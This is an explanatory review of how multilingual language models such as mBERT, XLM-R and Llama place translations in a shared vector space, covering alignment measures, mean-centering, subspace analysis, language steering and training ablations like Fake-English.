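# Shared geometry across languages in multilingual language models

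## What it means for a model's languages to share a space

A multilingual language model is a neural network trained on text in many languages at once. As it processes a text, it computes vectors, long lists of numbers that each specify a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In many of these networks, a sentence and its translation have vectors at nearby or corresponding points, though the vectors also differ by language. This pattern is called a shared space, or shared geometry, and researchers disagree about how significant it is.

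The subject grew out of a puzzle about multilingual BERT (mBERT), a single network that Google trained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages and released in 2018. These Wikipedias cover many of the same subjects, but Wu and Dredze (2019) report in *Beto, Bentz, Becas* that the training used no links between words, sentences or documents in different languages. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) add in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* that the input was not labelled by language and that no part of the training explicitly pushed translations towards similar vectors.

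mBERT could still apply what it learned from a task in one language to the same task in others. Wu and Dredze tested it on XNLI, where the model must decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. According to *What makes multilingual BERT multilingual?* (2020), XNLI's makers kept an existing English training set and had people translate the test questions into 14 other languages. Wu and Dredze trained mBERT on the English examples alone. It then correctly answered 82.1% of the English questions, 74.3% of the Spanish, 69.3% of the Chinese and 50.4% of the Swahili. Guessing would give about 33%.

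Pires and colleagues got a similar result with simpler tasks. After training to pick out names of people, places and organisations in English text, mBERT scored 90.7 out of 100 on English, 77.4 on Dutch and 69.7 on German. After training to label parts of speech in Urdu, it labelled 91% of Hindi words correctly, although Urdu uses the Arabic script and Hindi uses Devanagari. Spoken Hindi and Urdu are very close, so this was an easier test than the different scripts suggest. After training on English, it labelled 49% of Japanese words correctly. An English-only BERT scored near zero when the name-finding task moved to a language in another script, so the multilingual training had contributed something. Pires and colleagues guessed that strings common to all the languages, such as numbers and web addresses, had led the model to represent the rest of the vocabulary in a shared space.

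### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. One version of Meta's Llama splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). mBERT uses a single vocabulary of about 120,000 tokens for all its languages, so the string "DNA" starts from the same vector in an English article and in a Chinese one.

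The starting vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, an operation called attention mixes in information from other positions in the text, and a second operation transforms the result. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. mBERT has 12 layers, and each hidden state has 768 numbers, so a ten-token sentence produces 120 hidden states, not counting the starting vectors. A word's location in the model's space therefore depends on the layer and on the rest of the sentence. To get one vector for a whole sentence, researchers often average the hidden states of its tokens at a chosen layer, as Pires and colleagues did.

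Two training methods matter here. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the original BERT model, which learned by filling gaps in text. The training procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, hides most of them, and adjusts the network's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the original tokens more probable. Given "She wore a ring on her ____ all day", the network can use the words on both sides of the gap. Next-token training instead supplies "She wore a ring on her" and adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Attention in such a network covers only the current and earlier tokens, since otherwise it would include the token to be predicted.

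Both kinds of network are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. An encoder model takes in the whole text and learns to fill in masked words. A decoder model learns to predict the next token from the preceding ones, and it can write text by adding one token at a time. This difference affects any comparison between languages, because every hidden state in an encoder can reflect the whole sentence, while in a decoder only the hidden state at the last position can, and languages put different words last.

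Much of the research uses mBERT, XLM-R or the Llama models. mBERT and XLM-R are encoders. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues trained XLM-R on more than two terabytes of web text in 100 languages, again without any translations (*Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, 2019). Meta first released the Llama models in February 2023, and the review *LLMs4All* (2025) classes them as decoders. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, by Meta's Llama Team (2024), describes the third generation as multilingual by design, with up to 405 billion parameters.

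### How researchers compare two languages inside a model

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser (2024), in *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment*, a survey of the field, give the formula for vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

To get the top of the fraction, multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the products. The bottom is the product of their lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. A small invented case shows how it behaves. Suppose a model's vectors had only three numbers, of which the first depended on the language and the other two on the content. (*Dedo* and *casa* are Spanish for "finger" and "house".)

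| Word | Vector | Cosine similarity with "finger" |
|---|---|---|
| finger | (2, 1, 0) | 1.0 |
| house | (2, 0, 1) | 0.8 |
| *dedo* | (−2, 1, 0) | −0.6 |
| *casa* | (−2, 0, 1) | −0.8 |

Translation retrieval tests whether an item's nearest neighbour among candidates in another language, measured by the cosine similarity of their vectors, is its translation. For example, "The bridge closed on Monday" passes if the closest of a thousand Spanish sentences is "El puente cerró el lunes". A random choice would succeed one time in a thousand. In the invented model, "finger" passes because its similarity to its translation is −0.6, which is higher than its similarity of −0.8 to the other candidate.

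It passes even though "finger" is much closer to "house" than to *dedo*. Hämmerl and colleagues distinguish two standards for this reason. Write u₁, u₂ and so on for the vectors of items in one language, v₁, v₂ and so on for their translations, and s for the similarity score. Weak alignment requires only that the translation beat every other candidate in the target language:

s(uᵢ, vᵢ) > s(uᵢ, vⱼ) for every j other than i

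Strong alignment requires the translation to beat the other items in the source language as well:

s(uᵢ, vᵢ) > s(uᵢ, uⱼ) for every j other than i

The invented model meets the weak standard but not the strong one. *Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers* (2023) points out that weak alignment can score highly when the two languages are far apart, as they are here. The gap in the table is a constant shift, so subtracting each language's average vector (its language centroid) would put "finger" and *dedo* on the same point.

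Both measures can mislead. Hämmerl and colleagues warn that the average similarity in a model's space can be high, in which case a cosine of 0.9 means little unless we know how unrelated sentences score. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2019) observe in *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* that spotting keywords could be enough to retrieve a matching sentence. For example, if only one Spanish candidate mentions a bridge, a rough match on "bridge" will find it, even if the rest of the sentence matches poorly.

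Zero-shot transfer means training a model on a task in one language and testing it on the same task in another, without training it on any examples of the task in the second language. For example, researchers might train a model to classify English film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, then test it on Spanish reviews. To do this, they attach a small output layer, called a prediction head, to the last hidden states and train it on the English examples, usually adjusting the rest of the network too.

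Transfer can succeed where cosine similarity is poor, because the head can give weight to some directions and ignore others. In the invented model, a head that detects body parts needs only the second number, so after training on English words it would work perfectly on Spanish ones, despite the cosine of −0.6. Hämmerl and colleagues conjecture that, in general, transfer should work if some linear projection of the vectors makes task-relevant features outweigh language-dependent ones, and if the head finds that projection. They argue that strong alignment guarantees such a projection, but that the projection can exist without strong alignment. Libovický and colleagues caution that success on a task does not directly show that a model represents similar things similarly across languages, since a task model can also use information about which language it is processing.

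Activation patching is an intervention that copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. In Lincroft and colleagues' example, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter saves the hidden states from the Eiffel Tower run, then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the hidden state at one layer and one token position with its saved counterpart. If the output changes to "Paris", that state was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts, and if the output stays the same, the information was elsewhere.

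The choice of prompts determines what an activation patching experiment can detect. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) suggest copying states from the Italian prompt "Il Colosseo è dentro" into its English equivalent. Only the language differs, so any effect should come from the parts of the model that track language. Copying from "The Louvre is in" instead changes the landmark but keeps the language, so any effect should come from the parts that track the landmark. They also note that a state can be sufficient to produce an answer without being necessary for it, because another component may supply the same information as a backup.

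### Alignment, interchangeability and language-independent meaning

People who say that a model's languages share a space may be making any of three claims, and they often use evidence for a weaker claim to support a stronger one. The words "finger" and *dedo* are enough to show how the three claims differ.

Alignment means that translation equivalents, which are words or sentences that translators treat as having the same meaning, occupy corresponding positions, either directly or after a simple map such as a shift or a rotation. The invented vectors are aligned because subtracting 4 from the first number of either English vector gives its Spanish counterpart.

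We can't infer from those positions how the later layers use them. The network could hold two separate stores of facts, one active when the first number is positive and the other when it is negative. The English store would connect "finger" with "hand", "glove" and "ring", and the Spanish store would connect *dedo* with *mano*, *guante* and *anillo*, so the network would have learned each connection twice. Retrieval would be perfect, but if an experimenter copied the state for *dedo* into an English run of "The finger is part of the", the English store would stay inactive, and the network might output *mano* or nonsense instead of "hand".

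Interchangeability is the claim that a state produced in one language has the same effect when placed in a computation in another. If it held for this pair, this experiment would have come out differently. The patched run would still have ended in "hand", and the same would hold for gloves, rings and whatever else the experimenter tried. The claim is only as broad as the set of prompts used to test it. Patching tests it directly. Zero-shot transfer partially supports it by showing that a head trained on English states also works on Spanish ones, but only for one task and perhaps through only a few directions in the space.

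Language-independent meaning is a stronger claim than interchangeability. It requires the shared content to be the same whichever language expresses it, and interchangeability could hold without that. Spanish *dedo* covers toes as well as fingers, so a person has ten fingers and twenty *dedos*. Suppose a network that learned mostly from English turns *dedo* into exactly the state it uses for "finger". The two states would be interchangeable in every computation, but the model would put the number of *dedos* at ten, because both words would be represented by the English category. A model with language-independent content would have to distinguish digits of the hand from digits of the foot in either language, and use context to determine which of them *dedo* refers to.

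The claim could also fail because the common state might record only which words usually appear nearby. "Finger" and *dedo*, for example, both appear near words for gloves, rings and nails. Whether such a record could count as meaning is a philosophical question that neither retrieval nor patching answers.

### The older idea of an interlingua

People hoped for a representation that belongs to no language long before neural networks existed. In the 17th century, Descartes and Leibniz proposed dictionaries that would assign universal number codes to ideas, and John Wilkins published a full scheme for a philosophical language in 1668. Machine translation researchers took up the idea in the 1950s and 1960s and called such a representation an interlingua. An interlingual system converts the source sentence into an abstract representation, then generates the target sentence from that representation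 alone.

An interlingua was attractive partly because it required fewer programs. Direct translation among 104 languages needs a separate system for each ordered pair, or 10,712 systems. With an interlingua, each language needs one program to analyse it and one to generate it, or 208 in total. But an interlingua was difficult to write because its designers had to decide in advance which distinctions it would make. A scheme with one symbol for "finger" needs revising when Spanish is added, because "dedo" means both finger and toe, and a more varied set of languages requires more such revisions. A 1980s project in Utrecht used a modified Esperanto to avoid designing an interlingua from scratch.

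A language model's shared space forms as a side effect of training the network to predict words. It comes with no list of symbols and definitions, so researchers have to use measurements and interventions to infer what a given direction represents. Unlike an interlingua, which is designed to be neutral between languages, the shared space cannot discard the source language. To fill a gap in a Spanish sentence, mBERT has to produce a Spanish token, and because the input carries no language marker, the hidden states must preserve the information that the text is Spanish. A learned space can still be neutral to some degree, at some layers and for some kinds of content.

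Hämmerl and colleagues doubt that languages could ever share a space completely. Two languages' vectors may form differently shaped arrangements because cultures divide up meanings differently, concepts translate imperfectly, or the training text for one language is scarcer or covers other subjects. They suggest that it may be impossible to force all languages into one arrangement without also removing information about context and language that the model needs.

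## Where translations lie in multilingual encoders

The simplest account of the space inside mBERT or XLM-R treats each vector as a sum. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020), in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, hypothesise that one part of a sentence's vector identifies its language and hardly changes from sentence to sentence, while the rest captures the sentence's meaning in a language-independent way. For a sentence in language L:

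vector = c(L) + n

Here c(L) is the language-identity component and n is the language-neutral component. The equation only requires n to be about the same for a sentence and its translation. So n does not have to be meaning alone, because translations also tend to have similar lengths, similar grammar and the same proper names.

A two-number version of the earlier "finger" and *dedo* model shows what the equation predicts. The first number depends only on the language and the second only on the content. (*Chien* is French for "dog" and *voiture* for "car".)

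| Word | Vector | Cosine similarity with "dog" | Vector after mean-centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (4, 2) | 1.0 | (0, 2) |
| car | (4, −2) | 0.6 | (0, −2) |
| *chien* | (−4, 2) | −0.6 | (0, 2) |
| *voiture* | (−4, −2) | −1.0 | (0, −2) |

In a two-dimensional example, the English centroid is (4, 0) and the French centroid is (−4, 0). Raw cosine similarity places "dog" closer to "car" than to its French translation, *chien*. Subtracting each language's centroid from its words, called mean-centering, makes "dog" and *chien* coincide.

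Centering is not guaranteed to bring translations together. If *chien* were at (−4, −2) and *voiture* at (−4, 2), the French centroid would not change, and centering would move *chien* to the same point as "car". So where centering does bring translations together, the content of the two languages must already be arranged in much the same way.

The result also depends on which texts are averaged to get the centroid, because the centroid can reflect their subject matter as well as their language. If three quarters of the French sample were about dogs, the French centroid would be (−4, 1), and centering would move *chien* to (0, 1) and *voiture* to (0, −3).

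### One offset for every sentence

If the equation holds, the step from an English sentence to its German translation is c(German) − c(English) for every sentence. Pires and colleagues tested this on mBERT with 5,000 sentence pairs. They subtracted each English vector from its German counterpart, averaged the differences, and added the average to every English vector. The nearest German vector then belonged to the correct translation more than half the time at all but the lowest layers, compared with 0.02% of the time for a random pick. English–Russian and Hindi–Urdu gave similar curves. Accuracy fell again in the last few layers, possibly because predicting the missing word requires more language-specific information there.

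Computing the offset that way requires translations. Libovický and colleagues instead used separate texts in each language, averaging the vectors of about 100,000 Wikipedia sentences per language to get a centroid. They reasoned that function words such as "the" and "of" appear in nearly every sentence and so weigh heavily in the average, while subject matter varies and mostly cancels out. They then ran several tests before and after subtracting the centroids. For two of the tests, they also tried a linear map, which can rotate and stretch the space, fitted on 500 to 3,000 translated sentences per language pair.

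| Test | Model | Unchanged | Centered | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language identification (accuracy) | mBERT | 96.0% | 85.3% | – |
| | XLM-R | 95.0% | 84.6% | – |
| Sentence retrieval (accuracy) | mBERT | 77.6% | 83.8% | 98.3% |
| | XLM-R | 88.3% | 92.3% | 99.6% |
| Quality estimation (correlation) | mBERT | none | 0.005 | 0.163 |
| | XLM-R | none | 0.001 | 0.190 |

The retrieval test used 3,000 sentences in six languages. Centering removed roughly 30% of the errors in both models, and the linear map removed nearly all of them. A constant shift therefore explains only part of the difference between languages, but a single linear map can correct most of the rest.

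Quality estimation, which means predicting how many edits a human translator would need to make to a machine translation, is harder. Libovický and colleagues tested it on translations from English into German. The distance between the vectors of the source sentence and its translation was almost useless as a predictor, even after centering. A regression they trained on the task reached a correlation of 0.362 using only mBERT's vector for the English sentence. The difficulty of the source sentence therefore predicted the number of edits better than any comparison with the translation did. These vectors are good enough to find a translation among thousands of other sentences, but their cosine similarity is too coarse to separate a good translation from a flawed one.

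Two papers report different effects of centering on language identification with mBERT. In their 2019 paper, Libovický and colleagues reported that centering cut a linear classifier's accuracy from 91.9% to 28.5%. The 2020 paper reported a much smaller drop for 73 languages, where random guessing would score about 1.4%, so by its figures most of the language signal remains after centering. The 2020 paper ran the same test on older, static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. Accuracy there fell from 99.5% to 2.3%, which is chance level for the 44 languages involved. A linear classifier could use only a constant offset to identify languages in those embeddings, but it could use other evidence in mBERT.

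Related languages tend to have similar centroids. When Libovický and colleagues grouped mBERT's centroids by similarity, the groups matched the historical language families with a score of 82.4 out of 100, against 62.1 for a random baseline. XLM-R scored 69.3. Family is not the only influence, though. In *Inducing Language-Agnostic Multilingual Representations*, Zhao, Eger and colleagues (2020) list mBERT's distances from English as 17.7 for Indonesian, 18.5 for Spanish and 24.8 for Bengali. Indonesian is the closest of the three, even though it is the only one outside English's language family.

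Centroids also contain a component that isn't specific to any language. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) studied *multilingual-e5-large-instruct*, a model that turns texts into vectors for search, and found a cosine similarity of 0.973 between its average vector for English and its average over ten languages. Most of the English centroid is therefore common to all ten languages. A large common vector inflates every cosine similarity, which may be why Zhao and colleagues found that XLM-R's last layer gave scores near 1 to random German–English word pairs as well as to translations.

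Centering removes this common vector along with the language offset, so some of its benefit could come from removing that vector. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) found that, in a translation model, subtracting one overall average improved the grouping of words by concept, and subtracting each language's own average improved it about twice as much.

### The subspace each language occupies

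A language's centroid is the average of its vectors and doesn't measure their spread. In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) also measured the spread, for 88 languages in a 12-layer version of XLM-R. They ran about 262,000 tokens of web text per language through the model. At each layer, they used singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the directions in which a language's hidden states vary most around their centroid. They kept enough directions to account for most of the variance, a median of 335 out of 768.

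A centroid and a set of directions define an affine subspace, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a flat sheet in a room. The centroid fixes the sheet's position and the directions fix its tilt. Two languages might have parallel sheets in different places, or sheets that tilt differently.

Chang and colleagues found out which by flattening hidden states onto a sheet and measuring the damage to the model's predictions. For a hidden state x, the projection onto language A's subspace is

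Proj_A(x) = V_A V_Aᵀ (x − μ_A) + μ_A

where μ_A is the centroid and the columns of V_A are the chosen directions. The formula subtracts the centroid, discards everything outside the chosen directions, and adds the centroid back. The flattened states then continue through the remaining layers. The measure of damage is perplexity, which is low when the model gives high probability to the correct tokens.

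Flattening a language onto its own sheet raised perplexity only slightly, even though it discarded more than half of the dimensions. Flattening it onto another language's sheet raised perplexity a great deal. But this also moved the hidden states to the other language's location, so Chang and colleagues tried a version with language B's directions and language A's centroid:

Proj_B,μ_A(x) = V_B V_Bᵀ (x − μ_A) + μ_A

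In the middle layers, this was only moderately worse than using language A's own sheet. Most of the damage came from the change of location, which implies the sheets are nearly parallel.

They checked this with a direct measure of distance that ignores centroids. It uses each language's covariance matrix, K, which records how much the hidden states vary in each direction:

distance(K_A, K_B) = √(Σ log² λᵢ)

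The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K_A⁻¹K_B. If two languages vary equally in every direction, every λᵢ is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and the distance is 0. To make other distances easier to interpret, Chang and colleagues calculated how far they would have to rotate a subspace to put it at a given distance from its original position. The distance between Spanish and Chinese at layer 8 corresponded to a rotation of two degrees, or to stretching or shrinking every axis by a factor of 1.53. In layers 6 to 11, the average distance between languages corresponded to a rotation of less than five degrees, or to scaling by a factor of less than 1.6.

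The numbers are striking for languages as different as Spanish and Chinese, but translations can be misaligned even on parallel sheets. In the two-number model, swapping *chien* and *voiture* changes neither the French centroid nor the French spread, so a retrieval test would detect the swap but these two tests would not. Chang and colleagues also acknowledge that their sample favours similarity, since 52 of the 88 languages are Indo-European, two are African and none is Native American.

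### Moving a text to another language's centroid

If the difference between two languages' centroids encodes language identity, adding it to the hidden states should change the language of the model's output. Chang and colleagues tested this with every pair of languages. They counted a token as part of a language's vocabulary if it made up at least one in a million tokens of that language's web text. They set aside 945 tokens that nearly all the languages use, mostly punctuation, numbers and short strings of Latin letters. Without intervention, 75% of XLM-R's predictions were in the input language's vocabulary. Because vocabularies overlap, 10% were also in the target language's.

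They then shifted the hidden states by μ_B − μ_A and projected them onto the target language's subspace. The target language's share rose to 47% and the input language's share fell to 21%. The shift and the projection had similar effects when applied separately, each raising the target share substantially but by less than the two together. So later layers use these directions to select an output vocabulary. The measure counted any common word of the target language, so it doesn't show whether the model produced the right words.

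In *A Study of Cross-Lingual Ability and Language-specific Information in Multilingual BERT*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2020) added a multiple of the centroid difference to mBERT's hidden states at one layer. For English to German at layer 10, adding the difference once converted 40% of the eligible tokens into German, adding it twice converted 75%, and three times 95%. The translations were poor. BLEU-1, which scores the output's word overlap with a reference translation, never rose above about 12 out of 100 for German or 23 for Chinese.

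One of their examples suggests why. A small shift towards French turned "The girl that can help me is all the way across town" into "girl qui can help me est all la way across town". "That", "is" and the second "the" became French, while "girl", "help" and "town" stayed English. Stronger shifts converted more function words, and the strongest produced mostly commas. This fits the idea that centroids mainly record a language's most frequent words.

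The shift barely improved zero-shot transfer. Liu and colleagues trained mBERT on English XNLI questions, then shifted the hidden states of other languages towards English at test time. Average accuracy rose from 61.8% to 62.2%, but accuracy in Spanish and French fell slightly. A prediction head can learn to ignore a constant offset, so removing the offset improves accuracy little.

### What the language-neutral directions encode

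To see what the languages have in common, Chang and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups of vectors. They used languages as the labels to get language-sensitive directions. The hidden states grouped loosely by language family along these directions in the middle layers, and more by script in the early layers and the last one.

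With token positions as the labels, LDA gave directions along which the hidden states form curves, spirals and rings. The plots show a token's approximate position in the text, whatever its language. These directions are language-neutral because, by design, XLM-R adds the same position vector to, for example, the 17th token of every text before the first layer.

Part of speech is a better test, since nothing in the input marks a token as a noun or a verb. Chang and colleagues took labels from Universal Dependencies, a collection of grammatically annotated texts in many languages. They found directions along which nouns, verbs and adjectives form separate clusters, each mixing tokens from different languages. The model aligned these categories across languages without being trained to.

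Language-neutral features therefore don't necessarily encode meaning. "Dog" and *voiture* (French for "car") would lie close together along a part-of-speech direction because both are nouns, even though their meanings are unrelated. Information about token position could even inflate retrieval scores by helping to match sentences on length, since long sentences usually have long translations.

Grammatical structure is another thing that languages can share without sharing meaning. In "The dog chased the red car", "dog" and "car" both depend on "chased", and "red" depends on "car". The path from "dog" to "red" therefore has three links. Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, looked for a matrix B that makes distances between mBERT's hidden states match the number of links:

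‖B hᵢ − B hⱼ‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

The formula subtracts one word's vector from another's in the same sentence, so any constant language offset cancels out. This leaves what would remain after centering, without requiring an estimate of the centroid.

Chi and colleagues tested 11 languages. A matrix trained on a language's own sentences recovered 76.8% of the syntactic links on average, about 22 points more than the better of two simple baselines. A matrix trained on the other ten languages recovered 70.4%, and one trained on all 11 recovered 74.1%. The joint matrix therefore achieved 88% of the gain that single-language matrices made over the better baseline. Gains levelled off once the matrix had 64 to 128 dimensions, so the syntactic subspace is a small part of the full space.

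Word order does not explain this result very well. Matrices trained on languages that nearly always put adjectives before nouns, such as German and Chinese, linked French adjectives to their nouns correctly 84% of the time when the adjective came before the noun and 86% when it came after it. But the sharing was uneven. A matrix trained on the other languages recovered only 51.3% of the links in Chinese, compared with 66.3% for a matrix trained on Chinese and 44.2% for the baseline.

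### Removing the directions that separate languages

Centering subtracts the same vector from every sentence in a language. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations*, instead delete every direction along which the languages' centroids differ. They put the centroids side by side as the columns of a matrix M and use SVD to split it:

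M ≈ μ1ᵀ + M_s Γᵀ

The vector μ is the part common to all the languages, and 1ᵀ is a row of ones that copies it into every column. The columns of M_s are the directions in which the centroids differ, and Γ records each language's position along them. The method keeps μ at right angles to M_s, so that deleting the differences leaves the common part intact. For any sentence vector e, the cleaned vector is

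a = e − M_s M_sᵀ e

In the two-number model, M_s is the horizontal axis, and the operation sets every word's first number to 0. It moves a French word at (−5, 2) to (0, 2), whereas centering would move it to (−1, 2). The operation is also the same for every language, so it can be applied to a new sentence without knowing which language the sentence is in.

Xie and colleagues tested retrieval on Tatoeba, a collection of sentences in 36 languages with English translations. Their results include those for LaBSE, an encoder trained on translations.

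| Model | Unchanged | Mean-centering | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 37.53% | 39.57% | 44.64% |
| XLM-R | 57.68% | 61.08% | 65.05% |
| LaBSE | 95.47% | 95.56% | 95.54% |

Deleting directions helps, but the gains are much smaller than the gap to LaBSE. Either content aligns much less well across these 36 languages than across the six in the earlier retrieval test, or deleting directions is not enough to uncover the alignment.

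The effect was larger when candidate answers in many languages competed. Xie and colleagues tested a version of mBERT trained to match questions with answers in the same language. On the task of finding an answer in a different language from the question among these candidates, its ranking score rose from 5.89 to 23.76 out of 100 after removal. Its score for answers in the question's own language fell from 84.57 to 81.57.

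In mBERT, they also found that the similarity between English and each other language in the removed component had a correlation of 0.69 with the similarity of the two languages' syntax, according to a database of expert judgements. In the remaining component, the correlation was −0.27. This is compatible with Chi and colleagues' finding of shared syntax, because they measured which words depend on which within a sentence, while the database records how whole languages differ, for example in word order. A model can represent those dependencies in the same way across languages and still encode the differences between languages. Languages with similar syntax are also often related and share vocabulary, so the correlation does not establish that the removed directions encode syntax as such.

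### The same measurements in newer models

Newer encoders still separate languages. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) plotted vectors from multilingual-e5-large, a search model, and the languages formed regions with little overlap. Suppressing the units most associated with particular languages reduced the separation.

Most recent work concerns decoder models, which the additive equation fits only partly. If the equation were exact, subtracting a maths problem's English vector from its Swahili vector would cancel n and leave c(Swahili) − c(English), which lies entirely within the directions that separate the centroids. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured how much of the actual difference lies within those directions in four decoder models, including Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-Z1-9B. They derived the directions from translated competition problems in 11 languages, using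 essentially Xie and colleagues' method, and tested them on school-level problems.

The directions captured the least just past the middle of each network, where they accounted for between 24% and 45% of the squared length of the differences. In two of the four models, the directions in which hidden states vary most overall, which can be found without any information about language, did slightly better. So more than half of what translation changes at that depth varies from problem to problem or lies in other directions. Some of it may come from differences in wording and tokenization. These vectors also come from the last token of the prompt, whereas most encoder studies averaged over a sentence, so the figures do not show that decoders are less additive than encoders.

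The states still contained information about language after the directions were removed. A linear classifier trained before the removal dropped to between 24% and 36% accuracy in three of the models. But when Punglia and colleagues trained a new classifier on the edited states, it identified the language more than 99.7% of the time. A classifier can detect even a tiny difference if it is consistent, so this accuracy is little evidence of how large the remaining language component is. A more thorough method, LEACE, adjusts the vectors so that no linear classifier can separate the given labels. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) uses LEACE to split decoder states into language-specific and language-agnostic parts.

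Accuracy gains from edits of this kind can also be misleading, because the model may answer in the wrong language more often. In Qwen2.5-7B, an edit along ten directions raised accuracy on the school problems from 62.8% to 65.8%, but the share of answers in the language of the question fell from 99.8% to 80.6%. The share of answers that were both correct and in the right language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%, whereas an edit along a single direction raised it to 64.2%.

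Centroids still identify a sentence's language well. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, ran 400,000 parliamentary sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French through Llama 3.2 1B. At the first, middle and last layers, 98% or 99% of the sentences were closest to their own language's centroid. Martins and Dunn conclude that language organises the space more than content does at every layer. Their test does not rule out aligned content, because in the two-number model *chien* is also closest to the French centroid, even though its content matches that of "dog" exactly.

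Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, shifted the output language of a newer model, Qwen 3.5-2B, by finding the single direction that best separates English from Chinese and pushing hidden states along it while the model answered English prompts. At layer 18, with a push of five times the average distance between the languages, 99.4% of the output characters were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a push of equal size in a random direction. Shifts between English and Spanish also worked, so the effect does not depend on a change of script. With moderate pushes, the output was often fluent text on the subject of the prompt, clearly better than the half-converted sentences from mBERT.

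### What positions leave undecided

Chang, Liu, Srivastav and their colleagues all moved the language-identity component in their interventions, and showed that later layers use it to choose an output language. By contrast, the evidence about the language-neutral component consists almost entirely of measurements of where vectors lie. These measurements cannot show what produced the alignment, because mBERT's languages share strings, parameters and much of their subject matter. They also cannot show whether the network does the same thing with the same content in two languages.

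The imagined network with separate English and Spanish stores of facts is an example of the second problem. Centering, retrieval and subspace distances would not distinguish it from a network with one shared store, but activation patching would.

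## Training experiments that remove shared words, parameters and word order

To find out what produces the alignment, researchers train new models without one of its possible causes, such as shared strings or shared parameters, and check how much alignment remains. These models are usually trained on only two languages.

### The anchor hypothesis

An anchor token is a string that occurs in the training text of both languages, such as "Paris" or "2019". Pires and colleagues suspected that anchor tokens cause the rest of the two vocabularies to align. Suppose English and Spanish articles both mention "DNA". The network starts from the same vector for "DNA" in both languages, but when it fills gaps near that token, it has to predict "cell" in English and *célula* in Spanish. The smallest adjustment that achieves both may be to give "cell" and *célula* similar vectors. Those two words would then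 have the same effect on the words around them, such as "nucleus" and *núcleo*, which would align in turn.

Wu and Dredze also found that mBERT transferred better between languages with more word fragments in common. But such languages, English and Spanish for example, tend to have similar grammar too, which could explain the correlation equally well.

### English with no shared characters

K, Wang and colleagues (2019) removed the anchor tokens in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*. They added a large constant to the number that encodes each character in their English Wikipedia text. The result, which they called Fake-English, has the grammar, meanings and word frequencies of English but shares no characters with any other language, not even digits or commas.

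They then trained BERT models on two languages at a time, with up to a gigabyte of Wikipedia text in each. They paired each second language with real English in one model and with Fake-English in another. After training each model on XNLI questions in its version of English, they tested it on questions in the second language.

| Second language | Trained with English | Trained with Fake-English |
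|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.3% | 70.9% |
| Russian | 66.4% | 65.7% |
| Hindi | 60.1% | 59.6% |

Anchor tokens added between 0.5 and 1.4 points. In named-entity recognition, Fake-English scored slightly higher than English for Spanish and Hindi, and 2.9 points lower for Russian. Only the Russian difference was statistically significant.

So these encoders could transfer without anchor tokens. Spanish also stayed 11 points ahead of Hindi when neither shared any strings with Fake-English. K and colleagues attribute such gaps to structural similarity, though the Hindi Wikipedia is also smaller. They define structure as every property of a language that does not depend on its script, including word order, word endings and word frequency.

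The researchers swapped random pairs of tokens within each training sentence, in both languages, which changed the word order but kept the same tokens in each sentence. With the heaviest shuffling, entailment accuracy fell from 70.9% to 62.5% for Spanish, from 65.7% to 53.6% for Russian and from 59.6% to 43.1% for Hindi. Scores for finding names fell much further, with Hindi dropping from 62.9 to 2.9. Some of this loss may be unrelated to transfer, because a model trained on scrambled sentences learns less about each language.

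Another experiment replaced the second language's text with random words drawn at their natural frequencies. Accuracy dropped to between 34% and 36%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. For Spanish, accuracy was 35.4% with random words, 62.5% with shuffled sentences, which preserve which words occur together, and 70.9% with normal sentences. Most of the transfer therefore seems to come from which words occur together, although the comparison is rough because both languages were shuffled but only one was replaced with random words.

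### Separate layers for each language

Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, removed more ingredients, using encoders with eight layers that learned English alongside French, Russian or Chinese. To get rid of anchor tokens, they attached a language label to every entry in the vocabulary, so that "Paris" became two unrelated tokens. To add anchor tokens, they used a bilingual dictionary to replace up to 15% of the words in the training text with translations. They also tried drawing the second language's text from a general web crawl instead of Wikipedia. These are the XNLI results:

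| Change | French | Russian | Chinese | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 68.7% | 68.3% | – |
| No anchor tokens | 72.1% | 67.5% | 67.7% | −1.1 |
| Extra anchor tokens | 74.0% | 69.8% | 72.1% | +1.8 |
| Different text sources | 74.2% | 65.8% | 66.5% | −1.4 |
| Separate layers 1–3 | 72.4% | 65.0% | 63.1% | −3.4 |
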